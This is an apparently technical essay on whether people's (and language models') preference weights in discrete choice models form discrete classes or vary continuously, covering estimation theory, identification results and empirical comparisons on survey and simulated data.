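The model with nine classes and the model with two normals have the same number of parameters, and their log-likelihoods differ by 0.5, so this survey gives almost no reason to prefer either. The first divides the drivers into nine types, with identical tastes within each type, while the second divides them into two broad groups whose members' tastes differ a lot.

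Among latent class models, the BIC is lowest with 8 classes and the AIC with 25. But the single normal has a much lower BIC than any of them, so a researcher who compared only latent class models would report eight types of driver without learning that a simpler continuous model beats them by the same criterion. (Eight also happens to be the smallest number of classes that can vary in all seven weights, though that may be a coincidence.)

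The eight classes are easy to describe as types of people. The largest, with a quarter of the population, strongly prefers a conventional car, and another cares far more about the purchase price than the rest. But the weights of each class are estimated imprecisely. Train estimates that class 1 has a price weight of −2.4 with a standard error of 7.0, whereas the average price weight in the population is −3.7 with a standard error of only 0.5. Some of the uncertainty about class 1 arises because the standard errors come from refitting the model to resampled data, and the same class may get a different number in each refit. The standard deviations of the weights are somewhat smaller with 8 classes than with a normal distribution, but about the same with 25 classes.

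A mixture component also need not be a separate cluster. In the two-normal model, the average weight on the conventional car is −1.7 in one component and 0.7 in the other, but the standard deviation is about 2.4 in both. The components overlap so much that the combined distribution of this weight has a single peak.

Train tried a third approach, fixing the points in advance and estimating only their shares. When he doubled the range covered by his 10,000 points, the average price weight went from −4.6 to −6.5, while the log-likelihood improved by only 4. So very different distributions of weights can fit the same choices about equally well, even with thousands of points.

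### Why the best-fitting distribution comes out as classes

The nonparametric maximum likelihood estimate of $G$ is the distribution, with no assumption about its shape, that gives the observed choices the highest probability. Lindsay (1983), in *The Geometry of Mixture Likelihoods*, proved that under quite general conditions such an estimate exists and needs no more points than there are distinct observations. For choice data, an observation is a question together with its answer, or a person's whole sequence of questions and answers under the panel likelihood. Reaching the highest possible likelihood in the car survey would therefore take at most 508 classes.

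The proof is geometric, and Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, in *A Conditional Gradient Approach for Nonparametric Estimation of Mixing Distributions*, apply the same geometry to the logit model:

1. Suppose there are $n$ distinct observations. For any fixed weights, the logit formula gives a probability for each of them, and these $n$ numbers are the coordinates of a point in $n$-dimensional space.
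2. The averages of such points fill a region called their convex hull, and by Carathéodory's theorem from the previous section, $n + 1$ logit points are enough to reach any place in it.
3. The likelihood rises whenever any of the $n$ probabilities rises, so the best place in the region must be on its boundary, and there $n$ points are enough.

Some of these points may have infinite weights. Jagabathula and colleagues interpret such a point as a type of customer who rules out some products and chooses among the rest by the ordinary logit formula.

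This shows that some list of classes fits at least as well as any continuous distribution. It doesn't yet show that the continuous distribution fits worse. For that, consider the function

$$D(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{L_i(\beta)}{P_G(i)}$$

where $n$ is now the total number of answers, $L_i(\beta)$ is the logit probability of the $i$-th answer for someone with weight $\beta$, and $P_G(i)$ is the probability of that answer under the fitted distribution. Moving a small share of the population to weight $\beta$ improves the fit exactly when $D(\beta)$ is greater than 1. Polyanskiy and Wu (2020), in *Self-regularizing Property of Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimator in Mixture Models*, explain what this implies at the best fit. $D$ is then at most 1 everywhere, and the fitted distribution puts all of its probability where $D$ equals 1.

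With a single weight, $D$ is a sum of logit curves, and such a sum can't equal 1 along a whole interval unless it equals 1 everywhere. If the model reproduces the observed shares for every question exactly, $D$ is 1 everywhere and a continuous distribution may tie with a list of classes. This happened above with two questions, where the normal and the pair of classes at 0.16 and 1.76 gave the same two probabilities. If the match isn't exact, $D$ equals 1 only at isolated values, and the estimate has to consist of classes. With many different questions, chance variation in the answers makes an exact match practically impossible, so the estimate is a list of classes even if the true weights are normal.

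### How many classes appear

The best results on the number of points concern a simpler problem, in which each observation is an unknown mean plus normal noise and $G$ is the distribution of the means. Polyanskiy and Wu show that, unless $G$ has heavy tails, the estimate of $G$ from $n$ observations will very probably have at most a constant times $\log n$ points. They use moment matching to explain why more points would be useless. A mixture with $k$ points, chosen to match the moments of $G$, approximates the continuous mixture with an error that shrinks exponentially in $k$. At a suitable multiple of $\log n$ points, the error is so far below $1/n$ that replacing the continuous mixture with the finite one would, with probability close to 1, leave all $n$ observations unchanged. No statistical method could then reliably tell which of the two produced the data.

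Han, Shen and Wu (2026), in *Self-regularization and structural adaptation of NPMLE for Gaussian mixture models*, tighten the bound for means that lie in a known bounded range. For a one-dimensional mean, the number of fitted points grows no faster than $\log n / \log\log n$. They also prove that if $G$ has finitely many points, the number of fitted points stays bounded as the data grow, though it may exceed the true number. In principle, one could test for classes by checking whether the number of fitted points levels off as the sample grows. But $\log n / \log\log n$ is only 4.1 for ten thousand observations and 5.3 for a million, so it would be hard to distinguish slow growth from none.

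It isn't clear how closely these rates apply to logit models. Choice data often contain few distinct answers, so Lindsay's bound may already be low.

Polyanskiy and Wu also remark that the known guarantees on how accurately the estimate recovers the distribution of the observations would hold equally well if one blurred every point with a very narrow normal distribution. The blurred estimate would be continuous, so the guarantees give no reason to believe that the true distribution consists of points just because the estimate does.

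In applied work the number of classes also depends on when the researcher stops adding them. The algorithm of Jagabathula and colleagues starts from a small model and repeatedly adds the customer type, itself a logit, that most improves the fit, recalculating all the shares each time. In their case studies they set a maximum number of types, partly because too many can make predictions worse. Heckman and Singer's 1984 estimator for durations, such as spells of unemployment, leaves the number of points open, but according to *Duration Dependence and Nonparametric Heterogeneity*, many studies allow at most two or stop looking for more when they run into numerical problems. Similarly, if a flexible fit to a language model's choices returns three classes, that number may reflect how many answers the researcher collected and when they stopped adding classes.

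Some flexible methods don't return classes. *Mixed logit with a flexible mixing distribution* (Train, 2016) describes the shape of the mixing distribution with polynomials, splines (smoothly joined pieces of curve) or step functions, which can also approximate any distribution. With polynomials or splines, the estimate is smooth even if the true weights fall into classes, because the researcher chose smooth building blocks.

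## Can data tell discrete from continuous weights?

In principle, data can tell discrete from continuous weights. If the logit formula holds exactly and the attributes vary continuously, the choice probabilities determine the whole mixing distribution, including whether it consists of discrete classes. But researchers only have estimates of those probabilities, and even when the errors are tiny, very different distributions can fit the estimates. Having several choices from each decision maker helps a lot, partly because it gives information about the spread of tastes that doesn't depend on the shape of the noise distribution.

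### Identification in principle

A mixing distribution is identified if no other distribution gives the same choice probabilities. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved that this holds for mixed logit without assuming a particular shape for the distribution, such as the normal. The attributes need to vary only over a small range. One of the paper's two arguments also gives a way to compute the distribution from the choice probabilities.

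A simple case shows how this can work. Take three options, two of them identical, and let the third have $x$ more of a single attribute. Its share is

$$P(x) = \int \frac{e^{x\beta}}{2 + e^{x\beta}}\, dG(\beta) = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{9} M_1 x + \frac{1}{27} M_2 x^2 - \frac{1}{81} M_3 x^3 - \frac{5}{972} M_4 x^4 + \dots$$

where $M_r$ is the average of $\beta^r$. The slope of the share at $x = 0$ gives the mean weight, the curvature gives $M_2$, and each further derivative gives one more moment, because none of the coefficients in front of the moments is zero. Derivatives at a point depend only on what happens very close to it, so a tiny range of $x$ is enough. For normal distributions, and for all distributions on a bounded range, no other distribution has the same moments. (The log-normal is a well-known exception.) The two classes at 0 and 2 from the previous section have an $M_4$ of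 8, against 10 for the normal distribution that they imitate, so the exact share curves differ.

The third option matters because choices between two options can't distinguish a population split evenly between weights of 3 and −3 from one in which everybody has a weight of 0. If the two options differ by $x$, people with weights $\beta$ and $-\beta$ choose the first with probabilities that add up to 1, so both populations choose it 50% of the time at every $x$. In the three-option menu at $x = 1$, the split population chooses the third option 47% of the time and the indifferent one 33%. Bradley–Terry mixtures have the same problem. If the class is drawn afresh for each comparison, two equally large classes with exactly opposite scores give the same choice probabilities as coin flipping. The mixture that Chawla and colleagues fitted to language models has a separate term for coin flipping.

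According to Iaria and Wang (2024), in *Real Analytic Discrete Choice Models of Demand*, the proof by Fox and colleagues also rules out interactions among attributes, even though McFadden and Train's approximation theorem needs them. (In the tea example, one can't vary the sugar while holding its square fixed.) Iaria and Wang give a result that allows interactions but requires enough options to separate the attributes. It also requires some variation in a constant for each option that shifts its utility by the same amount for everybody. They show that the choice probabilities of a mixed logit are a *real analytic* function of these constants, meaning that near any point the function equals a power series. Its values on a small range therefore determine its values everywhere. One can then remove the known noise from the full curve and recover the weights.

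Both results require a continuous variable. If each unit answers one question from a fixed list, Carathéodory's theorem implies that more answers will never rule out discrete classes, provided the model can have enough of them.

### If the noise isn't logistic

Suppose a bus company offers a discount worth $c$ units of utility to every commuter, and commuters differ in how much they like the bus, $b$. A commuter takes the bus if $c + b + \varepsilon$ is positive, where $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the noise terms for the bus and the car. Varying $c$ reveals the distribution of $b + \varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is known to be logistic, we can recover the distribution of $b$ from it. But if the shape of $\varepsilon$ is unknown, two classes of commuters with $b = 2$ and $b = -2$ and logistic noise give the same bus share at every $c$ as commuters with identical tastes and noise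 whose density has two humps.

Fox (2017), in *A Note on Nonparametric Identification of Distributions of Random Coefficients*, proves that one can still identify the joint distribution of weights and noise, but under much stronger conditions. For each option, one attribute must have a weight of the same size and sign for everybody and must range over the whole number line. The other attributes must also vary continuously. Fox calls this sort of condition "not particularly attractive" but argues that some version of it is necessary. Suppose commuters differ only in their noise, which can take any value. Their choices at a discount of 5 show how often the noise lies below −5, but if the discount never exceeds 5, the data don't show how the noise is distributed below −5. Fox also cites an earlier result of his with Gandhi, but it assumes a finite number of types, so it can't help decide whether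 the number of types is finite.

Changing the shape of the noise can also have the same effect on choices as changing the distribution of an ordinary weight. The logistic curve is exactly an average of normal curves with different spreads, so a chooser with a fixed weight of 1 and logistic noise has the same choice probabilities between two options as one with normal noise and a continuously varying weight. Two classes with normal noise and weights of 0.77 (in 56% of cases) and 0.44 (in 44%) also match the logistic curve to within 0.001 at every $x$, while the best single weight, about 0.59, misses by up to 0.01. Given enough answers, a researcher who wrongly assumed normal noise would find two classes in a population where everyone has the same weight.

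Errors can look like classes under the logit formula too. If everybody has a weight of 1 but answers at random 10% of the time, the choice probability is $0.9\,\sigma(x) + 0.05$. A latent class model gives the same probability when 10% of the population has a weight of 0 and the rest have a weight of 1.

A theorem by Sandomirskiy and colleagues gives analysts a reason to prefer the logit formula, but it doesn't show that the noise in people's choices, or in a language model's, is logistic. They show that models with normal noise break one of the theorem's conditions. Depending on how the analyst applies the noise to a pair of decisions, either the predictions for one choice change when an unrelated choice is added, or a worse option can have a higher probability than a better one.

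### Why the estimates are unstable

Even if the assumed noise distribution is correct, recovering $G$ is an ill-posed problem, meaning that small errors in the data can cause large errors in the estimate. This is because averaging over the noise smooths out the detail in $G$, and recovering $G$ means undoing that smoothing.

In the bus example, the slope of the bus's share as $c$ changes equals the density of $b$ smoothed by the logistic density. We can treat the density of $b$ as a sum of waves of different lengths. The table shows how much the smoothing shrinks each wave.

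| Length of wave (units of utility) | Factor by which the noise shrinks it |
|---|---|
| 4 | 14 |
| 2 | 980 |
| 1 | 9.5 million |

Recovering the wave of length 2 requires multiplying the corresponding wave in the measured slope, along with its measurement error, by 980. But short waves are what distinguish a class from a narrow hump. Replacing a class with a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 changes its waves of length 4 by only about 10%, but removes over 80% of its waves of length 1.

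The derivatives in the three-option example have the same problem. At $x = 0.1$, the predictions for weights of 0 and 2 differ from those for normal weights by about 0.000001, and a study would need roughly a trillion answers for that difference to reach two standard errors. So local variation in the attributes is enough for the theorem, but telling the two kinds of weights apart in practice takes much larger variation.

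*Linear Regression Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Nonparametric Distributions* (Bajari, Fox and Ryan, 2007) estimates the share of each type in the population by linear regression. This is possible because, for a finite number of types, the choice probabilities are a linear function of the shares. The estimates can be unstable because neighbouring types predict almost the same choices. In a choice between two options with $x = 1$, a population in which everyone has a weight of 1 picks the first option 73.11% of the time, and one split evenly between weights of 0.9 and 1.1 picks it 73.06% of the time. Without constraints, the regression could return huge positive shares next to huge negative ones. The paper imposes inequality constraints. The natural ones, which prevent negative shares, often leave only a few types with a share above zero, so the result looks like a latent class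 model whether or not the population has classes.

### Repeated answers to one question

Suppose each choice unit answers the same question $T$ times, and its probability of answering A is a number $p$ that differs between units. The probability that a unit gives A exactly $s$ times is

$$\binom{T}{s} \int p^s (1-p)^{T-s}\, dF(p)$$

where $F$ is the distribution of $p$ across units. Multiplying out the bracket leaves only powers of $p$ up to $T$, so the answers depend on $F$ only through its first $T$ moments. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, make this point for any set of coins with different biases. And by the same moment matching as for weights, some distribution with at most $\lfloor T/2 \rfloor + 1$ points has the same first $T$ moments as $F$.

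For $T = 3$ this means two classes. Suppose $p$ is spread uniformly between 0 and 1. Then a unit gives 0, 1, 2 or 3 A's with probability 1/4 each. Two equal classes with $p \approx 0.211$ and $p \approx 0.789$ give the same four probabilities, so three answers per unit can't distinguish them from the uniform distribution, however many units there are.

A fourth answer per unit can distinguish the two classes from the uniform distribution. Under the uniform distribution, 20% of units split their answers two and two, compared with 16.7% under the two classes. With about 580 units, that gap reaches two standard errors. But three classes can match the uniform distribution's first five moments, so ruling out three classes takes at least six answers per unit.

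If the weights are discrete, data can confirm it, given enough answers per unit. *The Sparse Hausdorff Moment Problem, with Application to Topic Models* (2020) gives a minimum of $2k$ answers per unit for verifying that a source has $k$ classes, even with exact statistics. For two classes with probabilities $a$ and $b$, four answers are enough because the average of $(p-a)^2(p-b)^2$ is zero and depends only on the first four moments. Any other distribution with those four moments must also have an average of zero, so all of its probability must lie on $a$ and $b$. In *Moment Matrices*, Lindsay (1989) derives a statistical test for the number of points from the determinants of moment matrices. With real data, though, two narrow humps give an average only slightly above zero, and telling it from zero may take many units.

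The case $k = 1$ requires two answers, and Tian and colleagues give an example. They used data on about 8,000 litters from the Norwegian Kennel Club to test whether some dog litters have a higher chance of male puppies than others. The estimated first two moments of that chance were about 0.497 and 0.249. If every puppy had an even chance of being male, the moments would be 0.5 and 0.25, and any variation between litters around an average of 0.5 would raise the second above 0.25. Given the size of the data set, Tian and colleagues could not distinguish the distribution from a single point at one half.

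Repeated answers also avoid the problem with the shape of the noise, as long as a unit's answers are independent given its $p$. In the example of people who answer at random 10% of the time, everyone has the same $p$, so the repeats show no variation between people and the false class disappears.

For the whole distribution, however, the limits are severe. Tian and colleagues measure error by the earth mover's distance, the average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. However many units there are, every method has an average error above $1/(4T)$ for some distributions. Their own guarantee for a method based on moments is an error of at most

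$$\frac{\pi}{T} + 3^T \times (\text{sum of the errors in the moments})$$

The factor $3^T$ reflects the same ill-posed problem. At $T = 10$ it is 59,049, so the guarantee would be vacuous even if the moments were estimated from 100,000 units.

Maximum likelihood does better. With $N$ units and $T$ answers per unit, Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) show in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* that its error shrinks at the rate $1/T$ when $T$ is at most about $\log N$. For larger $T$, up to a limit that grows with $N$, the rate is $1/\sqrt{T \log N}$. Both rates are the best possible. At the second rate, going from a thousand units to a million reduces the error only as much as doubling the number of answers per unit. Vinayak and colleagues also note that many distributions can tie for the best fit. Very often, though, no distribution could produce the observed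 counts exactly, and then the best fit is again a short list of points.

### Finding a unit's class

With long enough sequences, one can say which class a particular unit belongs to. Suppose there are two equally common classes, one choosing A with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. Each A multiplies the odds in favour of the first class by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$, and each B divides them by 1.5. For a unit in the first class, the expected log odds after $n$ choices are

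$$n\,(0.6 - 0.4)\,\ln 1.5 \approx 0.081\,n$$

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to log odds of about 3.0, and the expected log odds reach that level after about 37 choices. At that point, a little over half of the units in the first class still have odds below 20 to 1, and about 11% have odds that favour the wrong class. Reducing that 11% to 1% takes about 130 choices. If the classes choose A with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the expected log odds pass 3.0 after two choices.

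If each unit makes one choice, observing an A makes the odds 1.5 to 1 that the unit belongs to the class that favors A, and the next choice comes from a different unit. The shares of A and B are then 50% each, as they would be if every unit chose A with probability 0.5.

Data with few choices per unit are common. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study platforms where users vote on which of two language models gave the better answer. They cite a data set from one such platform, LM Arena, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes each. Aiyer and Shao want to rank language models by average utility. This requires much less information than estimating the full distribution of preferences, but it is still impossible with one vote per user. For example, suppose 80% of users prefer model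 X by 0.5 units of utility and 20% prefer model Y by 3. Y has the higher average utility, by 0.2, but X wins 50.7% of the votes. X would also win 50.7% if every user preferred it by 0.03.

Repeats help here for the same reason as in the coin problem. For a user who prefers X with probability $p$, the utility difference is proportional to

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{p^k - (1-p)^k}{k}$$

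and $T$ repeated votes give an unbiased estimate of the first $T$ terms. Because Aiyer and Shao assume that utilities are bounded, the remaining terms shrink exponentially. If the closest two models differ by $\Delta$ in average utility, the number of repeats needed grows only like $\log(1/\Delta)$, and they prove that no method can improve on this growth. So a few repeats go a long way towards an average, while a worst-case error above $1/(4T)$ remains for the shape of the distribution.

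### What a study would need

To tell classes from smooth variation, a study needs many choices per unit, at least twice as many as the number of classes and preferably dozens. Some should repeat the same question, because inferences from repeats don't depend on the shape of the noise, and others should be different questions. If each unit is plotted by its choice probabilities on two different questions, the units fall at two points when there are two classes and along a curve when a single weight varies smoothly.

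The attributes also need to vary widely. Doubling all the differences between options doubles the spread of tastes relative to the noise, so noise that shrank a wave by a factor of 980 would shrink the same wave by a factor of only 14. But a utility function that is roughly linear over small differences may not be linear over large ones, and the curvature could be mistaken for variation in the weights.

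Finally, the menus should vary in size as well as content. If each unit makes only one choice, menus of two options hide classes with opposite weights, but adding a third option can reveal them.

It is easy to collect many choices from a language model but harder to keep the unit fixed, because earlier answers in a conversation can influence later ones. To prevent this, a researcher can copy the same opening conversation many times and ask each copy a single question. The answers then can't influence each other, and they share any preference weights that the opening has fixed. But if the weights vary from one answer to the next even with the same opening, each copy is a new unit with one choice.

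## What have comparisons on human choices and simulated data found?

Neither form is consistently better. In several travel surveys, latent classes fit better than a continuous mixed logit, while continuous models fit better in simulated shopping data and a pizza survey. Much of the difference comes from the researcher's decisions, such as which weights can vary in the continuous model, or whether the penalty for extra parameters is based on the number of people or the number of choices. In simulations, where the true weights are known, both forms usually recover people's weights about equally well.

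### Travel surveys where classes fit better

*A Latent Class Model for Discrete Choice Analysis* (Greene and Hensher, 2002; published in 2003) compared latent classes with continuous heterogeneity on a survey of 274 drivers in New Zealand. Each driver chose 16 times between a two-lane road, a four-lane road and a four-lane road with a grass median, which differed in travel time, cost and how long other cars would follow close behind. The table gives each model's log-likelihood and its penalised scores (lower is better), calculated with the usual formulas.

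| Model | Free parameters | Log-likelihood | BIC, counting 4,384 choices | BIC, counting 274 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | 7 | −4095.2 | 8,249 | 8,230 |
| Mixed logit | 7 | −3594.6 | 7,248 | 7,228 |
| Three classes | 23 | −3532.9 | 7,259 | 7,195 |

The three-class model has the best log-likelihood but uses 16 more parameters. The BIC penalty for each parameter is the logarithm of the sample size. The mixed logit has the better BIC if the sample size is the number of choices, and the three-class model does if it is the number of people. Both conventions are in use, and Train counted people in the car survey described earlier. There is a good argument for counting people under the panel likelihood, because each person gives only one draw from the mixing distribution.

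Greene and Hensher's mixed logit has as few parameters as the plain logit because only the three travel-time weights could vary, and each followed a triangular distribution whose width was tied to its mean so that nobody could prefer a longer trip. The latent classes could differ in every parameter, and they differ most in those the mixed logit held fixed. One class strongly prefers four-lane roads with a median (a constant of 3.07, against −0.29 in another class), and the cost weight is more than three times as large in one class as in another. The time weights on the two-lane road differ much less (−0.0089, −0.0090 and −0.0051). The classes may therefore fit better because more of their weights can vary, rather than because they are discrete.

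The two models also give different estimates of how drivers value travel time. On the two-lane road, the mixed logit estimate averages 7.36 New Zealand dollars per hour. The estimates for the three latent classes are 3.39, 7.33 and 1.26, which average 3.58 when weighted by class size. If travel time on that road rises by 50%, its predicted share falls by 9.3 percentage points in the mixed logit model and by 3.0 in the latent class model. Greene and Hensher concluded that the latent class model had stronger statistical support on this data set, but that it was "inconclusive" which model was better overall.

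In a follow-up, *A Comparison between Latent Class Model and Mixed Logit Model*, Shen, Sakata and Hashimoto (2006) compared the two models on two Japanese surveys about travel by monorail, car or bus. The log-likelihood of their three-class model was 366 points higher than the mixed logit's in one survey and 676 points higher in the other. They concluded that the latent class model performs better. But their mixed logit again let only the time-related weights vary between people, so it couldn't represent those who always take the monorail or never drive.

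The classes in the first survey clearly show such people. One class, with 14% of the population, has a monorail constant of 19.3, so its members almost always take the monorail. Another, with 59%, has a car constant of −18.6, so its members almost never drive. Both constants have very large standard errors, because once an option's probability is near zero, making its constant more negative hardly changes the fit. The study didn't include a mixed logit with normally distributed constants, which could also have represented strong attachment to one mode of transport.

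### Simulations with known weights

Simulations let researchers compare estimated weights with the true ones, which are unknown in a survey. Andrews, Ainslie and Currim (2002), in *An Empirical Comparison of Logit Choice Models*, simulated household purchases like those recorded by supermarket scanners and fitted both discrete and continuous models. The continuous models fitted the data better, but the two forms recovered each household's weights and predicted choices held back from fitting about equally well. The exception was data with few purchases per household, where the continuous models did very poorly. A possible reason is that a continuous model must estimate how far each weight spreads across households, and a few purchases per household provide little information about that.

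A few classes can recover the weights of many different households because the estimate for each household is an average of the class weights, with each class counted in proportion to the probability that the household belongs to it. If two classes have price weights of −1 and −3, a household that belongs to the first with probability 0.7 gets an estimate of −1.6. So the estimates for individual households can lie anywhere between the class weights, even though the model assumes that each household has the weights of one class.

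Andrews, Ansari and Currim (2002), in *Hierarchical Bayes Versus Finite Mixture Conjoint Analysis Models*, found much the same for simulated product ratings. The continuous model did well even when the true weights came from a mixture of several distributions, and the latent class model gave good estimates even for individuals. This robustness is useful for predicting sales, but it makes it harder to tell whether classes exist, because a model's good performance is little evidence for its assumptions if it also performs well when they are false.

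In a 2023 study, Goeken and colleagues simulated a population whose preference distribution had several peaks. They compared a model with a single normal distribution against latent classes, mixtures of normals and a model that doesn't need the number of components set in advance. Their main finding was that the single normal is highly robust in these conditions, so it can do well even when the population is divided into groups.

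In *Flexibility without foresight*, Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025) found that the better fit of mixed logit and latent class models did not improve forecasts on real data either, except when the forecasts used weights inferred from each person's earlier choices.

### Ten data sets and three kinds of pizza data

Keane and Wasi (2013), in *Comparing alternative models of heterogeneity in consumer choice behavior*, compared six models and found that none dominates. Three of them typically did better than both latent classes and the usual mixed logit with a normal distribution:

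- The generalized logit multiplies all of a person's normally distributed weights by a random positive number, which differs from person to person.
- The mixture-of-normals logit has several classes, each with its own normal distribution of weights.
- The third is a normal mixed logit with restrictions on the signs of some weights, so that, for example, nobody can prefer a higher price.

An earlier version of the study (2012) compared five models on ten data sets, leaving out the sign-restricted model. By the BIC, the generalized logit was best on four data sets, the mixture of normals on three, and a model in which only the random multiplier varies on three. The other two models, latent classes and a single normal, were not best on any.

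A random multiplier is useful because some people decide almost entirely by one attribute and others choose nearly at random. A multiplier close to zero shrinks all of a person's weights at once, which makes their choices look random. A normal distribution rarely produces this pattern, because every weight would have to be close to zero for the same person. Smaller weights can't be distinguished from larger noise, so the multiplier may reflect how carefully people answer the survey as much as what they want.

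Keane and Wasi (2016), in *How to Model Consumer Heterogeneity?*, give a fuller account of one pizza survey, in which 178 people each chose 16 times between two delivery services described by eight attributes. Keane and Wasi report the BIC using the number of choices as the sample size. The last column shows the BIC recalculated using the number of people. The parameter counts follow from their descriptions of the models.

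| Model | Parameters | BIC, counting 2,848 choices | BIC, counting 178 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | 8 | 3,378 | 3,356 |
| Four classes | 35 | 3,115 | 3,018 |
| One normal | 16 | 2,933 | 2,889 |
| Two normals | 33 | 2,919 | 2,828 |
| Generalized logit | 18 | 2,886 | 2,836 |

The generalized logit has the lowest BIC, by 33 points, if the sample size is the number of choices, and the model with two normals has the lowest, by 8, if it is the number of people. The four-class model has a higher BIC than all three continuous models either way. Its log-likelihood is about −1418, worse than the single normal's −1403, although it has more than twice as many parameters. The normal distribution covered all the weights in this survey and in Train's car survey, but not in the travel surveys. In Train's survey, too, the single normal had a lower BIC than the latent class model with any number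 of classes.

The ranking also depends on the kind of data. Keane and Wasi added a data set of real purchases, covering 4,123 shopping trips on which 129 households bought frozen pizza. They conclude that the generalized logit is excellent at capturing the departures from normality common in surveys, but that the mixture of normals is better for real purchases, where the departures are more general. According to another version of the paper, people are much more likely in surveys than in real purchases to decide by a single attribute or choose at random, and many seem fairly insensitive to price. Classes found in answers to hypothetical questions may therefore not appear in choices with real consequences.

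The continuous model can also change if the researcher describes the same preferences in different units. Some researchers assume a distribution for the weights, and others assume one for the amount of money people would pay for each attribute. A latent class model is the same under both descriptions, as Hess (2026) points out in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, because researchers can convert each class from one description to the other. But if the price weight and the value of time are independent normals, the time weight is their product, which isn't normally distributed. So a continuous model that does worse than a latent class model under one description might do better under the other.

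### Classes with a spread of weights inside

The mixture of normals contains both forms as special cases. Its mixing distribution is

$$f(\beta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, N(\beta \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

where class $k$ has share $\pi_k$, average weights $\mu_k$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ that says how much the weights vary within the class. If every $\Sigma_k$ is zero, this is a latent class model. If there is only one class, it is the usual normal mixed logit. Greene and Hensher (2013), in *Revealing additional dimensions of preference heterogeneity*, proposed a model of this type as a natural extension of latent classes. Chen et al. (2017), in *Modeling Multimodal Continuous Heterogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, give the motivation, which is that ordinary latent classes treat everyone in a segment as identical.

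The nested model lets a researcher ask how much of the variation in a weight is between classes and how much is within them:

$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\sum_k \pi_k (\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{between classes}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \pi_k s_k^2}_{\text{within classes}}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that weight in class $k$, and $\bar\mu$ is the overall mean. In a latent class model, all the variance is between classes. In Train's two-normal model of the car survey, the two classes' average weights on the conventional car were 2.4 apart, about the same as the standard deviation within each class. The variance between classes is at most $0.25 \times 2.4^2 = 1.44$, against 5.76 within them, so class membership explains no more than 20% of the variation. If the classes were equally large, even someone who knew the exact weight a driver put on the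 conventional car could guess the driver's class correctly only 69% of the time.

A large spread within classes therefore means a class isn't a group of people with the same priorities. In the pizza survey, the second class of the two-normal model has 43% of the population and large average weights on price, freshness, and hot and quick delivery. But the variances of these weights are also very large, so, according to Keane and Wasi, the class includes people who care a great deal about some of these attributes and people who care little about any. The second normal helps the model produce an unusually shaped distribution.

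A small estimated spread is better evidence for classes, but only if its confidence interval is tight, because replacing a class with a narrow normal distribution may change the choice probabilities too little to detect.

A discrete mixing distribution need not divide people into a few types who share all their priorities. Hancock and Buckell (2025), in *A generalised discrete mixture model to better capture preference heterogeneity*, revisit a model in which the weights can take their values in any combination. If eight weights have two possible values each and vary independently, the model has 24 parameters but 256 possible sets of priorities.

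### Classes that don't exist

Fitting a mixture of normals can also produce classes when the population has none. Bauer and Curran (2003), in *Distributional Assumptions of Growth Mixture Models*, showed this for models of how people change over time, which divide people into classes, each with its own average path and a normal spread around it. They simulated a single population whose measurements weren't normally distributed. Models with several classes fitted the data better than a model with one, and the estimates within the classes were largely uninterpretable.

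BIC can favor two classes when there is only one population, because one skewed curve looks a lot like a tall, narrow normal next to a low, wide one. Suppose we measure a trait directly in 100 people, and it follows an exponential distribution, with many people near zero and a few far above it. We could fit the data with two normals, one with 60% of the people, a mean of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the other with a mean of 1.87 and a standard deviation of 1.05. On average, this mixture's log-likelihood is more than 20 points higher than that of the best single normal. That improves BIC by more than 40 points, while the penalty for three extra parameters is 14, so BIC strongly favors two classes.

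Weights in choice models are probably often skewed, for instance if most people care a little about price and a few care enormously. Logit noise hides some of the skew, so it takes more data than in this example before a second class improves the fit, but in a large sample it would do so even if the weights came from a single skewed distribution. Allowing normal variation within each class doesn't solve this problem. One check is to fit a single skewed distribution, such as a log-normal, and see whether an extra class still improves the fit.

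Lubke and Neale (2006), in *Distinguishing Between Latent Classes and Continuous Factors*, tested when researchers can identify the correct form of heterogeneity. They simulated answers to sets of questions, generated by classes, by continuous traits such as the severity of a disorder, or by both. Researchers who fit only latent class models may find too many classes when the real cause is continuous, and those who fit only continuous models may find too many traits when the real cause is classes. But when Lubke and Neale compared all the forms, including hybrids, they usually identified the correct one. Their accuracy depended on how far apart the classes were and how many people each contained.

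This is encouraging, but one of the models they compared was the type that had generated the data. In Bauer and Curran's simulations, the model with a single normal population assumed the wrong shape, and the extra classes corrected for that. Real preference weights may not follow any of the distributions a researcher tests.

### When the algorithm stops too early

For a plain logit whose utility is a weighted sum of attributes, the log-likelihood has no local peaks below the highest one, so a search that keeps moving uphill will find the best fit if there is one. Mixtures don't have this guarantee. The log-likelihood of a latent class model can have several local peaks, and a search that starts near a low one may stop there. Greene and Hensher say good starting values seem to be "crucial", and Hess warns that local peaks are a concern for mixtures generally.

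Suppose 100 people each answer the same question 100 times. Forty of them choose A with probability 0.1, thirty with probability 0.5 and thirty with probability 0.9, and a researcher fits two classes. There are two natural solutions:

| Solution | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| Join the lower two groups | 70 people, $p \approx 0.27$ | 30 people, $p = 0.9$ |
| Join the upper two groups | 40 people, $p = 0.1$ | 60 people, $p = 0.7$ |

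The second fits better by about 96 log-likelihood points on average, but a search that starts at the first will stay close to it. Almost everyone in the middle group is far more likely to belong to the class at 0.27 than to the class at 0.9, so the expectation-maximization algorithm keeps assigning them to the class at 0.27.

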